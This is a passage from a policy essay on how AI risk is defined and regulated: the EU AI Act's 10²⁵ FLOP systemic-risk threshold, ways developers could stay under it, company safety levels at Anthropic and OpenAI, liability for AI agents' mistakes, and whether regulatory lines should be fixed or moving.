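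A second threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP, separates ordinary general-purpose models from those the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". The Act reserves that term for risks specific to the most advanced models, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Developers estimate the computation themselves. They must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold or they expect it to, according to another PPC Land article.

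Developers of all general-purpose models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

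An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment, to December 2027. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company never releases publicly.

### How technology overtakes a fixed line

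Suppose a company trained a model in 2023 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that each year afterward, better training methods halve the computation needed for the same abilities. The rate is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Year | Computation needed to match the 2023 model | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2024 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 2026 | 3.75 × 10²⁴ | No |

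By 2025 a developer could build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption. If the 2023 model could help someone attack a power grid, so could the new one, though defenses might have improved since.

Companies with growing budgets would meanwhile keep crossing the threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced. This second problem is the one that has worried European governments. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025).

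Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models but make the first problem worse. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would not have covered even the 2023 model in the example.

Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer stops at 16 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the presumption doesn't apply, although the two models would be almost identical.

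The developer could then put the savings toward longer reasoning when people use the model, which can improve results a lot. GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, did far better in ARC Prize's standard harness at maximum effort than at low effort.

The rules for modified models leave another gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three companies in turn each add 9 × 10²⁴. Each stays below a third, but together they add 90% of the original amount. If each modification counts separately, none of the three takes on the developer's duties.

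The Commission has some protection against all this, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its computation. To use that power well, though, it needs evidence of what models can do. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research center, describes one method, which combines scores on several benchmarks using weights from principal component analysis. The benchmarks include well-known tests in mathematics, coding and science. Leading models already score close to the maximum on such tests, so the Commission would have to replace them regularly.

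### Company safety levels

Anthropic and OpenAI test for dangerous abilities directly. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels. A model reaches a level when it crosses a capability threshold, and the company must then apply matching safeguards. A model reaches level 3, for example, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Level 3 safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is structured similarly, with thresholds called "High" and "Critical".

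In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI took the same approach that July when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology without firm evidence that it had reached that level. Laboratories treat unfamiliar pathogens in much the same way. This approach seems right for a weapons risk, because a false alarm leaves some biologists without answers to legitimate questions, while a missed danger could kill many people.

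The rule becomes harder to follow at higher levels. As models improve, they pass every test that could have shown they lack an ability, so a company can rule out less and less. The policy may then require safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, while rivals continue to release models. The company can then stop or change the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, without needing approval from any outside body, and dropped its promise to hold back unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short.

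The biggest difference from the biosafety levels is that AI companies write their own thresholds, run or commission the tests, and decide what the results mean. In the United States, public health agencies publish the biosafety manual, and a laboratory that wants to study Ebola can't rewrite it. The hazards of AI models are also harder to establish. Doctors know that Ebola is dangerous because they have seen patients die of it, whereas a company has to infer a model's danger from tests. Containing a model that millions of people are using is also a different task from containing a pathogen in a laboratory.

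Still, letting companies do this has some advantages. They know their own models best, and they can change a threshold in weeks, while European officials were still discussing a figure from 2023 three years later. Aguilera Briones finds differences between the companies' policies as of June 2026. At OpenAI, company leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the framework. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of policy changes, and says it wants independent outside review.

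### Who controls the definition

The table shows the audit of all five arrangements, along with what each one measures and what duty follows. Some entries, especially those on who gains, are inferences.

| Arrangement | What counts | Who judges | Who gains | Consequence | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | How somebody made the organism | Exporters and national authorities | Exporters, if the treaty doesn't apply | Controls on trade | The countries in the treaty |
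| Biosafety levels | Hazard of the agent and the work | The laboratory's biosafety officers | Laboratories, from a cheaper low level | Containment | Public health agencies |
| AGI clause, October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI, then a panel | OpenAI from "yes", Microsoft from "no" | Exclusive rights and revenue payments end | The two companies |
| EU AI Act | Generality, mainly through computation | Developers, with checks by the Commission | Developers, from a low estimate | Documentation and risk controls | The Commission for the 10²⁵ line, legislators for the definition |
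| Company levels | Dangerous abilities | The company | The company, from a quicker release | Security and safeguards | The company |

In almost every row, the party that makes the first judgment would save money by reaching a particular answer. This is hard to avoid, because that party usually has the best information. The arrangements differ more in what happens next. Somebody outside the laboratory writes the biosafety manual, and the Commission can check a developer's estimate, whereas nobody has the authority to overrule a company that rates its own model too low under its own policy. (It may still break a law, of course.)

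Aguilera Briones similarly argues that authorship, certification and revision can change separately, so people can improve one without first fixing the others. The 2025 expert panel moved part of the certification outside OpenAI but left the definition under private control. The public had no seat on the panel and no way to appeal.

Governments that borrow a definition are in an even weaker position. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it stopped suiting them, but a country that had copied the same definition into its law would have had no part in the talks. Aguilera Briones worries most about Latin America. The 19 countries in one regional index receive about 1.12% of the world's AI investment, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output. Such countries can't write every standard themselves, but they can pay for enough expertise to dispute a borrowed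 one and refuse changes they don't want.

Aguilera Briones admits to a professional interest in governments adopting this advice, but it is sensible anyway. The Cartagena Protocol applies a stronger version of it, because the countries that have to apply its definition can also amend it together.

### Who pays when a system goes wrong

Legislators can also use autonomy levels to decide who is liable. Driving is the clearest example, because the person in the car stops watching the road at level 3. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, uses a single test instead of the six SAE levels. A car passes if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to step in. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and a company that the government has authorized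 takes responsibility instead.

If a contract assigns liability for an AI agent's mistakes by the user's official role, the supplier can shift losses to the customer without making anyone check the agent's work. In the earlier example of the online shop, the model wrongly grants two refunds a day. Suppose each costs $50, and the contract says that the shop bears the losses when a clerk approves refunds, while the software supplier bears them when the model pays on its own. The supplier could then save $100 a day by adding an "approve" button, even if the clerk clicks it 200 times a day without reading anything.

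*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes this kind of drift in credit-scoring programs, which began as "decision-support tools" but came to make the decisions because human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. An autonomy certificate would record that a person approves each decision, but it wouldn't show whether that person exercises any judgment. A fairer contract would make the clerk's employer liable only if the clerk had the time, information and authority to reject a bad refund.

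### Fixed lines or moving ones

Engin and Hand think fixed categories suit AI badly, since the same model can summarize an article and advise a doctor. They want regulators to track three things continuously: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system runs, and who is accountable for the result. An emergency dispatch program, for example, might start by advising human dispatchers and end up sending ambulances itself. They would have regulators tighten oversight as the program approached certain thresholds, such as the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

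Engin and Hand don't want to abolish categories. Doctors measure height and weight on continuous scales, then use cutoffs of 25 and 30 on the body mass index to classify people as overweight or obese. Lenders score borrowers continuously and move the cutoff for a loan as the economy changes. Engin and Hand also accept that rules which change too often cause confusion, and compare such rules to a statistical model that reacts to random noise.

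The lending example is of limited help here because a bank that moves its cutoff mostly risks its own money, while a regulator's cutoff binds other people, who need to know about it in advance. A developer may plan a training run months ahead and needs to know which duties will apply when it ends. A court that reviews a large fine has to establish that the company broke a rule in force at the time. And if officials reconsidered the cutoff for every new model, each developer would have a reason to lobby for a small adjustment.

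Moving a line also makes records harder to compare. Engin and Hand mention that the frequency of autism diagnoses changed after doctors revised the criteria in 1987 and 1994. If regulators move the line for "systemic risk", the number of models above it will change even if the models stay the same.

A reasonable compromise is to measure continuously but move the legal line only on dates announced in advance, and only for future models. Regulators would also need a power to deal with urgent exceptions. The AI Act already has much of this, including a fixed line that the Commission can change without new legislation and a power to designate individual models. A review of the line was among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to an update.

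Even with a timetable, the Commission wouldn't know which way to move the line. To catch every model as capable as the one in the example above, it has to lower the line by half each year. To catch only the most advanced models, it has to raise the line as companies spend more on training. No single number can do both, so the Commission would have to choose one aim or set two lines.
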